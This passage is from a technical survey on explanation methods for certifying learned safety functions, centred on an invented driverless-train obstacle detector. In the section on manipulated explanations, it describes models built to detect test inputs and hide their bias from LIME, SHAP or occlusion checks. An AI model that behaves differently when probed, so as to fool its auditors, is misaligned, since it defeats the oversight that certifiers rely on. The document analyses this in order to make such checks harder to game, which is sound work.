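| Lidar first | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- The shares add up to the total, here 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.9.
- Two inputs that always add the same amount get the same share.
- An input that never adds anything gets zero.
- If the output is the sum of two models' outputs, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two models.

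All four concern how the output is divided, rather than what the model would do if an input changed, which is usually what a safety engineer wants to know. Suppose a second system scores 0.4 with the camera alone, 0 with the lidar alone and 0.9 with both. The camera again gets 0.65 and the lidar 0.25. But the train brakes only when the score is above 0.5, so if the lidar fails, the first system still stops for the person and the second doesn't.

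Calculating Shapley values involves leaving inputs out, but a network can't run with a pixel missing, so the software has to substitute a value from a baseline. SHAP, the best-known tool based on Shapley values, takes its baseline from the training data. A related method, integrated gradients, adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline picture, often all black, to the real picture. The exact Shapley formula requires the output for every possible set of inputs, which means four sets for two sensors and more than a million for 20 inputs. For pictures, the software therefore approximates by hiding whole blocks of pixels.

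### The impossibility theorems

The problem in the two-sensor example is general, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems apply to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and people often choose them for that reason.

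Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a statistical test. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows near some example, such as whether the score rises or falls when the picture gets brighter, and has only the attribution to go on. The test's sensitivity and specificity are its rates of correct answers for the two behaviours, each taken for the worst model in the class. The main theorem is that

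specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the example, with a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviours in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, meet the second condition at moderate sizes.

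The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the example and any chosen attribution value. Because the attribution also depends on the model's output at the baseline, one can change the model further from the example until the attribution takes the chosen value, without changing its behaviour near the example. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the example can therefore receive the same attribution.

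An example with a single input shows this. The input is brightness, with 0 for a black picture (the baseline) and 1 for the actual picture. Two models' "person" scores both rise steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual picture. Beyond that point, the first model's score stays at 1, while the second's drops to 0 by brightness 1.05. By completeness, the attribution is 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. Yet if sunlight makes the picture 5% brighter, a train using the first model brakes and a train using the second doesn't.

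This may be a worst case, and attributions may be more informative for networks trained on real data. But Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very simple family of one-input models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. They proved for a range of baselines that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the model's slope more than a quarter of the time. In their experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients also performed close to random guessing. The theorem doesn't rule out that a particular detector has extra structure that makes its attributions informative, but a supplier who relies on SHAP would have to say what that structure is and show that the detector has it.

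The theorems still allow some guarantees. For linear models, these methods recover the behaviour exactly. The gradient, which is the model's slope at the example, reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in an input, but it can fail for larger changes.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. Suppose the output can never change faster than L times the input. To find out whether changing one input by up to r moves the output by at least c, a user can try n random values. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

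1 − (1 − 2c/(Lr))ⁿ.

With L = 1, r = 0.05 and c = 0.01, five queries give 92%. When ten inputs vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching just over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A camera image has far too many pixels for this method, and someone would first have to establish L.

The train's occlusion check falls outside the theorem because occlusion isn't complete. In case 12, the drops in score add up to 1.05, more than the whole score of 0.92. Each drop comes from a direct query of the model, which establishes exactly what happens when a grey square covers that patch, but not the effect of any other change. The tests on 400 new photographs of track workers were also direct queries, and they answered the relevant question.

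*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, shows that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are strongly correlated. The proof requires only that some equally good models rank the inputs differently. Suppose one version of the detector relies more on the camera and a retrained version, with the same accuracy, relies more on the lidar. A ranking that is faithful to both versions has to change between them, unless it leaves the two sensors unranked. A changed ranking after retraining is therefore not in itself a sign of a fault.

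### Formal explanations and the case against Shapley values

A formal explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of inputs that guarantees the output. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, define it for a model f, an input x and a range Ω of permitted variations. A set X of inputs is an explanation if, for every x′ in Ω,

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in X ⇒ f(x′) has the required property,

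for example that the label stays the same. The complete input always qualifies, so researchers look for minimal explanations, from which nobody can remove an input without breaking the guarantee. One picture may have several minimal explanations of different sizes.

Imagine a brake controller on the train when a person stands far ahead, beyond the lidar's range:

| Camera | Lidar | Brake level |
|---|---|---|
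| Working | Working | 1 (gentle) |
| Working | Failed | 1 (gentle) |
| Failed | Working | 0 (none) |
| Failed | Failed | 4 (emergency) |

Both sensors are working, so the level is 1. The working camera guarantees level 1 whatever the lidar does, so the camera alone is a formal explanation, and the only minimal one. In this research, "relevant" means that an input appears in at least one minimal explanation, so the camera is relevant and the lidar is not.

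Shapley values give nearly the opposite impression. If a sensor whose state is unknown is equally likely to be working or failed, the average level is 1.5 when neither state is known, 1 when only the camera is known to be working, 0.5 when only the lidar is, and 1 when both are. The camera's Shapley value is then ½(1 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0, and the lidar's is ½(0.5 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.5. All the attribution goes to the lidar, even though the camera fixes the output and the lidar makes no difference to it.

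This pattern underlies a series of papers that began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023). *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) precisely defines several such failures, including an irrelevant input with a larger score than a relevant one, and a relevant input with a score of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" because it can lead people to overlook important inputs and study unimportant ones. It attributes this to the analogy with games, where every coalition of players is acceptable, whereas some sets of inputs should not count towards an explanation.

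One could reply that Shapley values and formal relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong. The critics have answered some objections of this kind. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that an irrelevant input is also missing from every contrastive explanation (a minimal set of inputs whose change could alter the output). In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they add that their definition of relevance follows one that logicians have studied since the 1990s, and that counting only the smallest explanations would not fix the scores. They also argue that some of their counterexamples are clear from the classifier's function alone.

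Judging by the brake controller example, both sides have a point. The lidar's score of −0.5 is a correct average, and it reflects how much the lidar matters once the camera has failed. The camera's score of zero is also correct, because a −0.25 and a +0.25 cancel. But the criticism refutes the usual reading of these scores, in which a score near zero means that an input had no part in the decision. That reading is dangerous for an assurance case, and Bilodeau and colleagues also reject it, with a different argument.

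### VeriX and the taxiing aircraft

Calculating formal explanations for a neural network requires a verifier, a program that can prove or refute a statement about the network for infinitely many inputs at once. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, built such a method on the verifier Marabou. The user chooses how far each free input may vary (ε) and how much change in the output is tolerable (δ, which is zero for labels). The algorithm then sorts the pixels into an explanation A and a set B of pixels that are free to vary:

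1. Rank the pixels by how much the output changes when each one is deleted or inverted, and start with the least influential.
2. Add the next pixel to B.
3. Check with the verifier whether the output stays within δ for every variation of the pixels in B by up to ε, while all other pixels keep their values.
4. If it does, leave the pixel in B. If the verifier finds a counterexample, move the pixel to A and save the counterexample.
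5. Continue until no pixels remain.

On the brake controller, the lidar would come first. Letting it vary never changes the level, so it goes into B. Letting the camera vary as well gives level 0 or 4, so the camera goes into A. Each saved counterexample is also useful as a counterfactual explanation.

Wu and colleagues proved that the pixels in A guarantee the output if the verifier never wrongly confirms a statement, and that A is minimal if the verifier also always reaches an answer. A check that runs out of time therefore makes the explanation larger than necessary but not false. Anchors, a heuristic method that picks out segments of a picture, offers no such guarantee. When Wu and colleagues pasted 1,000 other pictures behind each of its explanations for traffic signs, the output stayed the same every time for only 15 out of 100 explanations.

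Wu and colleagues also tried VeriX on a vision system for taxiing aircraft. A camera on the right wing photographs the taxiway, and a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline so that a controller can steer. The pictures are 27 by 54 grey pixels, and the network has two hidden layers with 20 and 10 neurons. Its average error on test pictures was 0.82 metres. With ε at 5%, the explanations mostly traced the centreline and the more distant edge line. They also included an area at the bottom middle of the picture, which Wu and colleagues interpret as the network checking whether the centreline is there.

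Wu and colleagues suggest that modest changes, such as changes in brightness due to weather, would therefore not compromise taxiing. This goes further than their theorem, which holds only while the pixels in the explanation keep the same values. A passing cloud changes the brightness of every pixel, including those on the centreline. The guarantee also concerns stability, not accuracy. VeriX explains the network's output whether or not it is correct, so if the estimate is two metres off, the proof shows that it will stay about two metres off.

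Running time is the other difficulty. VeriX needs one check per pixel, and the time for a check can grow exponentially with network size. Wu and colleagues timed it on three other networks using the taxiway pictures, with ε at 3%. Explaining one picture took 115 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, 387 seconds for one with two layers of 30, and 8,815 seconds (almost two and a half hours) for a small convolutional network, the type engineers normally use for images. At that last speed, the 400 cases in the train's explanation requirement would take 41 days on one computer.

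### How far the successors scale

Most later methods are designed to avoid checking pixels one at a time. VeriX+, described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), uses a binary search to free whole batches of pixels, and produces smaller explanations in less time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses abstraction and refinement, starting with a coarse version of the problem and adding detail where necessary.

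Inputs that can safely be freed, or allowed to vary, one at a time cannot always be freed together. Suppose a train brakes if either its camera or its lidar reports a person. When both report one, either sensor can vary safely while the other stays fixed, but if both vary, the train may not brake. FAME, by a team from Airbus, the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry and the Hebrew University, calculates an upper bound on how far each pixel could help each rival label overtake the correct one. It then frees pixels, starting with the least harmful, for as long as their combined bounds are too low for any rival to win. With those pixels free, it recalculates tighter bounds and tries to free more.

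On a convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME took 7.4 seconds per picture and left 322 features in the explanation on average, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and left 338. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, however, FAME's explanations were larger, with 333 features against 313. Because the bounds are approximate, FAME's explanations are minimal only relative to those bounds. Ensuring true minimality on the convolutional network took 138 seconds, which removes most of its speed advantage. A certifier might still accept explanations that are larger than necessary, because their guarantees remain valid.

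*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) covers the largest networks of the studies discussed here. Its algorithm, FaVeX, reuses work from earlier checks and separates the pixels that provably matter from those on which the verifier ran out of time.

| Method | Network | Time per picture | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Small convolutional, taxiway pictures | 8,815 s | Nothing, if every check finishes |
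| VeriX with approximate checks | Traffic signs, 106,416 ReLUs | 8,770 s | Explanation larger than necessary |
| FAME | Convolutional, traffic signs | 7.4 s | Minimal only relative to the bounds |
| FaVeX | Convolutional, 230,000 ReLUs, handwritten digits | 4,447 s | 249 pixels undecided |
| FaVeX | Same design, small colour photographs | 6,533 s | 266 pixels undecided |

The times come from different computers and different values of ε, so they show little more than the order of magnitude. The FaVeX figures for the largest network are averages over only three pictures. For the colour photographs, the explanation covered 733 of 1,024 pixels, counting the undecided ones, which is too many to show what the network relies on. These networks had also been specially trained to be easier to verify, and De Palma and colleagues describe them as small compared with those in many real applications.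 A two-megapixel railway camera delivers about 2,000 times as many pixels as one of these photographs.

### Which guarantees could support a safety claim

| Evidence | Claim it could support | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | How the score divides among the inputs, relative to a baseline | How the output responds when any input changes |
| Gradient | Whether the output responds to a very small change | The response to larger changes |
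| Repeated queries | That a few inputs have no large effect, with a stated probability | The assumed limit on how fast the output can change |
| Formal explanation | That one output survives every permitted change to the free inputs | That the output is correct, and anything about other pictures |

Developers can still use Shapley values to look for faults, but should not use them as evidence for a claim in an assurance case. A formal explanation could serve as such evidence. The train's certifier might replace the 60% threshold with a stricter requirement that the pixels on the person guarantee the detection, however all the other pixels vary within a stated range. Unlike the attribution share, this requirement has a definite meaning for each picture, and there is no doubt about the explanation's faithfulness as long as the verifier is sound.

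It might not have caught the ballast fault, though. Old, dark ballast differs from fresh, pale ballast by much more than 5% per pixel, so a detector that depends on pale stone could pass at that setting. Allowing the background to take any value would include old ballast, but also random noise and other patterns that no camera will record, and few detectors would pass. Real-world variation, such as a different kind of stone or a coat in another colour, is hard to express as a limit on each pixel.

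For safety, the best result is an empty explanation. Wu and colleagues note that this happens when no permitted change to any pixel can alter the output, so no pixel needs to be held fixed. An engineer could link such proofs in the system model to the claim that sensor noise does not turn a detection into a miss. However, each proof covers one picture, so extending the claim to the whole ODD still takes a statistical argument. As with any proof of stability, the engineer would still have to measure the detector's miss rate separately.

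## Computer experiments on faithfulness and fault finding

The proofs about Shapley values concern the worst model in a class, but a certifier has to judge one particular detector. Experiments on trained networks give a better idea of how explanation methods behave in practice. Some test faithfulness, usually by changing the model and checking whether the explanation changes with it. Others test whether explanations help people or software find faults.

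When researchers plant a fault instead of studying one the network acquired in ordinary training, they know the right answer, but they also determine how easy the fault is to find.

### Randomisation checks

If an explanation stays the same after a model's learning is destroyed, it can't be describing what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test methods that produce heat maps. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heat map with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a fresh network until it reproduced over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training pictures and can only guess on new ones, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained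 on the correct labels.

The first test took 17 steps on Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photographs, and was also run on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The label test used only the small networks. Both faults were planted and were about as severe as a fault can be.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM maps by guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

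Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several steps of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in its map, although the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original. The reason is that this method roughly multiplies the gradient by the input. An invented example with four pixels, two black and two pale, shows the effect:

| | Black pixel | Black pixel | Pale pixel | Pale pixel |
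|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Product, trained network | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Product, random network | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 2 |

In both networks, only the pale pixels receive attribution, because the other pixels are zero and zero times anything is zero. A viewer who ignores the signs of the attributions therefore sees the same shape in both maps. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, an image filter with no learned model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heat maps. On the train, a heat map that neatly traces a track worker may therefore reflect little more than the edges in the image.

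Later work gave mixed evidence on guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the weight test depends on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain and guided backpropagation both passed. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights, which agrees with the original result. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted both tests to object detectors, the type of model on the train.

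The weight test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes. The maps changed a great deal after randomisation, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test does not support that inference, because a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and drew the resulting noise would also produce a completely different map for each set of weights. Failing the test is a reason to distrust a method, but passing it does not show that the method's maps are faithful to the model.

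Researchers who favour using explanations in certification accept that the explanations also need checking. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *Explainable AI* that explanation methods can support audits of automated systems, but warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding. They call for measures of faithfulness and stability.

The train's occlusion check passes the weight test almost automatically, because every value comes from running the detector. It would still be worth the supplier spending an afternoon on the test, because it could reveal that the software that draws the maps was querying last year's version of the detector by mistake. In that case, randomising the current version's weights would leave the maps unchanged.

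### Disagreement between methods

Engineers could also run several explanation methods on the same output and see whether the results agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on four datasets that included tables, text and images. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the k most important inputs that two methods have in common:

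feature agreement = |top k of method A ∩ top k of method B| / k.

Suppose one method ranks the five most important regions of a railway picture as legs, torso, head, rail and ballast, and another ranks them as torso, signal post, legs, sky and fence. The lists share two of their five regions, so their agreement is 40%. Stricter measures also require the shared regions to have the same rank or the same sign.

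The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues consulted had no principled way of choosing between them, so some fell back on a favourite. This experiment had no planted fault or known right answer, so it can't show which method was wrong in any given case. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things about a model.

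The practical danger for certification is that a supplier can choose whichever explanation method gives a passing result. With six methods and a 60% threshold, it has six chances to pass. The explanation requirement for the train specifies occlusion with grey patches before anyone produces a map, so the supplier cannot try the other five. Agreement between methods would not be strong evidence either, because several methods that multiply the gradient by the input will agree on the outline of a bird even when the network is random.

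### Manipulated explanations

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who controls the model can deliberately make the explanations go wrong, whereas the failures described so far were accidental. LIME and SHAP both alter an input many times, run the model on the altered copies and summarise how the output changes. The altered copies tend to look artificial, so a model can be built to detect them.

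Slack and colleagues wrapped a biased classifier f and an innocuous one ψ into a single model:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

The experiments used data on criminal justice and credit, and f decided entirely by race or gender. The combined model was as biased as f on real people but behaved like ψ on the altered copies, so the explanations often ranked an innocuous feature first instead of race or gender. SHAP could also be fooled, though less easily than LIME. Because the bias was planted and deliberately hidden, the experiment shows that such deception is possible, but not how common it is.

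Occlusion has the same weakness, because real railway images don't contain the grey squares used in the test. A dishonest supplier could train a detector to recognise the squares and, when one appears, respond only to the person. Testing with real photographs, as in the ballast example, avoids the problem. The certifier could also reduce the risk by choosing the shape and colour of the patches after the supplier has frozen the detector.

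### Spurious cues that nobody suspects

Shortcuts such as the train detector's reliance on pale ballast are also called spurious cues, and finding them is one of the main reasons for using explanation methods. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these methods work when the person examining the model doesn't already know what to look for.

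In one experiment, researchers planted faults in image models by adding artificial cues to the training pictures, then confirmed that the models relied on those cues. They tested whether three kinds of explanation could reveal the faults: feature attributions, concept-based methods, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced an output. None was effective when the tester didn't know the cue, and the results were especially poor for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also wrongly pointed to cues that the model did not rely on.

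The result for blur was poor because an attribution map assigns importance to places in a picture, and blur affects a wide area rather than one place. If most of the train's pictures of track workers came from one camera with a slightly soft lens, and the detector learned to expect softness around workers, covering the worker would still lower the score sharply. The share of attribution on the person might be 80%, and the case would pass, but the detector would miss workers when the railroad fitted a sharper lens.

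A second difficulty with unknown cues is that a tester who does not suspect a cue may examine only pictures that lack it, and the maps may then look normal. A tester who suspects ballast can compare the maps for pictures with and without it. In the ballast example, the engineers were lucky that the cue was a visible region of the picture and that the random selection included a worker standing on ballast.

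The experiment tested particular methods on particular cues, so it doesn't show that explanation methods never reveal unsuspected faults. But a supplier can't cite clean-looking heat maps as evidence that a detector has learned no shortcuts.

### HUDD and the causes of a network's errors

Engineers have an easier task when they already know the network was wrong. They can then use explanations to sort its errors into groups with a common cause. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a tool for this built with IEE, a company that develops systems to monitor car drivers.

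HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output score and distributes it backwards through the layers. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and two neurons below contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. This produces a heat map for every internal layer as well as for the picture itself. The procedure then runs as follows:

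1. Collect the test pictures that the network got wrong and compute their internal heat maps.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of heat maps and merge similar ones into clusters.
3. Have engineers look at a few pictures from each cluster and name the likely cause.
4. From a large pool of new, unlabelled pictures, select those closest to the clusters.
5. Label only these, repeat pictures from small clusters so that rare causes carry equal weight, and retrain the network.

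Fahmy and colleagues applied this method to six networks. The errors were the networks' own mistakes on test images, not planted ones, although a simulator generated the images for four of the networks. If engineers look at five images per cluster, they inspect between 1.5% and 23% of the errors instead of all of them.

To find out whether the clusters meant anything, Fahmy and colleagues used the simulator's settings, such as head angle and how far the eye was open. They listed in advance the values likely to cause trouble, for example a gaze on the border between two directions. A cluster counted as explained if its pictures were at least 50% less varied in one of these settings than the errors as a whole, and were centred near a troublesome value. This was true of 13 out of 15 clusters for gaze direction, 8 out of 14 for open and closed eyes, and 15 out of 17 for head pose. (Elsewhere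 they count 16 clusters for gaze direction.)

The two unexplained head-pose clusters are perhaps the most interesting result. Their pictures showed white teeth, which never appeared in the training pictures and may have caused the network's errors. HUDD thus helped the researchers find a possible cause that was not on their list of expected causes. This is a better result than the spurious-cue experiment would suggest, but HUDD had a large advantage because it started from pictures that the network was known to have gotten wrong.

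Fahmy and colleagues compared retraining with HUDD against two alternatives that used the same number of newly labelled pictures, chosen at random. They repeated each run ten times. The table gives accuracy on the test pictures and includes only the better of the two alternatives in each case.

| Network | Errors | Clusters | Before | Random choice | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
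| Eyes open or closed | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Face landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Wearing glasses or not | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

HUDD outperformed random selection in every comparison, but most of the improvement came from having more images. Accuracy on face landmarks rose by 30.2 percentage points with HUDD and by 28.8 with random selection, so the heat maps account for 1.4 points. Their largest contribution was 2.1 points, for open and closed eyes. Differences this small can still matter in a safety function. For gaze direction, the random alternatives made the network slightly worse.

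The evidence for the safety analysis is weaker than the evidence for retraining. No engineers took part in the experiment, so the time savings and engineers' ability to name the right cause remain assumptions. Fahmy and colleagues say that a user study should follow. They also state in their summary that HUDD identified all the distinct root causes of the errors, but the experiment only counted how many clusters matched a cause. To count how many causes had a cluster, they would have needed a complete list of causes.

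*HUDD* (2022), a later description of the tool, argues that this kind of retraining helps engineers show that they have taken measures to improve safety. The same research group also developed an alternative, described in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), that groups errors by general image features instead of heat maps, partly because comparing heat maps requires a lot of computation when layers contain thousands of neurons. If such features group the errors equally well, the useful part of HUDD would be the clustering and not the explanation.

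A railway team could use either version on the detector's misses. Once an engineer has named a cluster's cause, the team could add the cluster to the system model as a loss scenario and link it to the relevant ODD condition. The 22 missed workers on old ballast are probably too few to cluster, though. Fahmy and colleagues had at least 506 errors for each network.

### ThirdEye and the prediction of failures

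HUDD analyses errors after testing, but a runtime monitor has to raise an alarm during operation, before an error causes harm. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the errors of a steering network, and found that heat maps were a better input for this than the camera images.

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into *ThirdEye*, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. They tested it on DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera pictures, driving at 30 miles per hour in a simulator. ThirdEye computes a heat map for each picture and reduces it to a single score. In one of the best settings, the score measures how much the average heat map value changes from one picture to the next, on the theory that heat maps stay steady when the network is confident. ThirdEye raises an alarm if the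 highest score in a time window exceeds a threshold, which Stocco and colleagues set so that about 5% of windows in normal driving would exceed it.

As written, the formula subtracts one map from the next and averages over all pixels, so the score equals the change in the map's overall brightness. Attention could move from the road to the trees without affecting the score, provided that the total stayed the same. So even where the monitor works, the reason may not be that it detects attention to the wrong thing.

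The researchers induced all 349 failures in the test set, in each of which the car left the road. About two thirds came from networks they had deliberately damaged, for instance with wrong training labels, and the rest from rain, snow, fog or darkness that was absent from the network's training data. When predicting one to three seconds ahead, ThirdEye raised an alarm before 99% of the failures (its recall), but only 44% of its alarms were correct (its precision). SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that measures how unfamiliar the camera image is, had a recall of 86% and a precision of 31%.

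*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), co-written by two members of the ThirdEye team, later tested ThirdEye against monitors based on two measures of uncertainty. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, and raises an alarm when their steering angles differ too much. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

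| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |

These figures cover 265 failures from the same collection of simulations. They differ from the original figures partly because Grewal and colleagues adjusted the time windows to each recording's frame rate and chose the best threshold for each monitor. With these changes, SelfOracle overtook ThirdEye on the combined score that both papers use, although ThirdEye remained better at detecting the damaged networks.

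Ensembles were clearly the best of the five. Three seconds before a failure, the ensemble of 50 caught 84% and ThirdEye 82%, so by then the ensemble's advantage was almost entirely that it raised fewer false alarms. ThirdEye was also about 105 times slower than the ensembles, because it has to compute a heat map for every picture.

The comparison may favour the ensembles. Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks to obtain uncertainty scores, and kept only those that drove reliably. The scores therefore appear to come from running healthy networks on recordings of failures by other networks, some of which were damaged. On a real vehicle, the ensemble would share its training data with the network that drives, so it could also have the same weaknesses, like any redundant detectors trained on similar pictures.

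Neither experiment measured how often false alarms would occur in ordinary service. ThirdEye's 5% false alarm rate is a target, and a monitor that met it exactly, with one-second windows, would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. The ensembles' target of 0.1% would mean one about every 17 minutes. Precision was high in the tests because failures were common in them. If a vehicle failed once in 1,000 hours, a rate of 0.1% per second would produce 3,600 false alarms for that one failure, and precision would fall from 96% to about 0.03%.

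A three-second warning may be enough for a car at 30 miles per hour, but it is also too short for the example train, which takes about 37 seconds to stop from 100 km/h. A monitor for the train would have to respond to poor conditions, as in the low-sun example, long before anyone appears on the track.

### Why finding faults does not show that none remain

How confident the engineers can be in the detector after fixing the ballast problem depends on the share of faults that the method finds. None of these experiments establishes that share for natural faults. HUDD comes closest, but it can group only the errors that occur on the test pictures. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of a driver whose head is turned so far that one eye is barely visible. Their simulator seldom generates such pictures, so a network could fail on nearly all of them and still have high average accuracy.

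Explanation methods cannot highlight conditions that appear in none of the test pictures, and some conditions will be missing. The test set for head pose contained 2,825 pictures. If a dangerous condition occurs in one picture out of 10,000, a random set of this size has about a 75% chance (e^(−0.2825)) of containing no example.

Software engineers sometimes estimate how many faults remain by deliberately adding others and measuring what fraction of those they find. Suppose the railway team trains 20 detectors, each with a different artificial cue, and the explanation check finds 16 of the cues, or 80%. If the same check has found four natural faults in the real detector, the team would estimate a total of 4/0.8 = 5, with one still undiscovered.

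The estimate assumes that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If the check finds only 40% of natural faults, the estimated total from the same four discoveries is ten, with six undiscovered. The spurious-cue experiment gives reason to expect that natural faults are harder to find, because people tend to plant cues they can picture, and the methods did worst on cues that were hard to see and that the tester did not suspect.

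## Engineering demonstrations in rail, road, air and space

The experiments on the tools HUDD and ThirdEye each covered one step in building or running a learned model. To certify a whole function, engineers have to combine many such steps with conventional safety work, and several publicly funded European projects have tried to work out how. Germany's safe.trAIn and the European Union's SAFEXPLAIN applied their methods to particular machines, while France's Confiance.ai modelled the engineering process. Research on digital twins instead uses models of a machine to explain its behaviour to the people who work with it.

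### safe.trAIn's safety argument

safe.trAIn tackled nearly the same problem as the invented train: how to get approval for a learned obstacle detector on a regional train with no driver. Sixteen partners led by Siemens worked on it from January 2022 to March 2025, among them three German technical inspection companies, TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD. Driverless trains already run on metros and other closed systems. On open lines, where obstacles can get onto the track, spotting them has always been the driver's job. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, TÜV Rheinland's final report on the project, writes that the company knew of no detection system that fully takes over this task.

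The project's argument starts from a list of things that tend to go wrong with learned models. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) introduced the method, and Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe how the project used it. The list for the train has 22 concerns, such as inaccurate data labels, overfitting and lack of robustness, and the safety case has to show that the engineers have sufficiently mitigated each one. For every concern, they do the following:

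1. Break the concern down into goals for this particular use. On a regional line, robustness includes coping with fog and heavy rain, which hardly matter to a vehicle inside a factory.
2. Turn each goal into a requirement that someone can verify, usually a threshold for some measurement.
3. Choose a method that produces the evidence, and assign it to a phase of development.
4. Compare the evidence with the requirement.

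The second step is the weak point. Zeller and Schnitzer concede that it may be impossible to determine how much a concern affects the safety of the whole train, so experts have to set the thresholds by judgement. The 60% threshold in the occlusion check has the same problem. The list of concerns comes from the literature and is not presented as complete, so a safety case that addresses all 22 covers the kinds of problems researchers already know about.

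The safety argument is part of a continuous development process that joins the railway's usual engineering and safety life cycles to a third one for data and learned models. When engineers retrain the detector, software can rerun many of the tests and add the results to the safety case, which the engineers write in goal structuring notation or something similar. A person still has to interpret some results, such as three-dimensional histograms of data quality.

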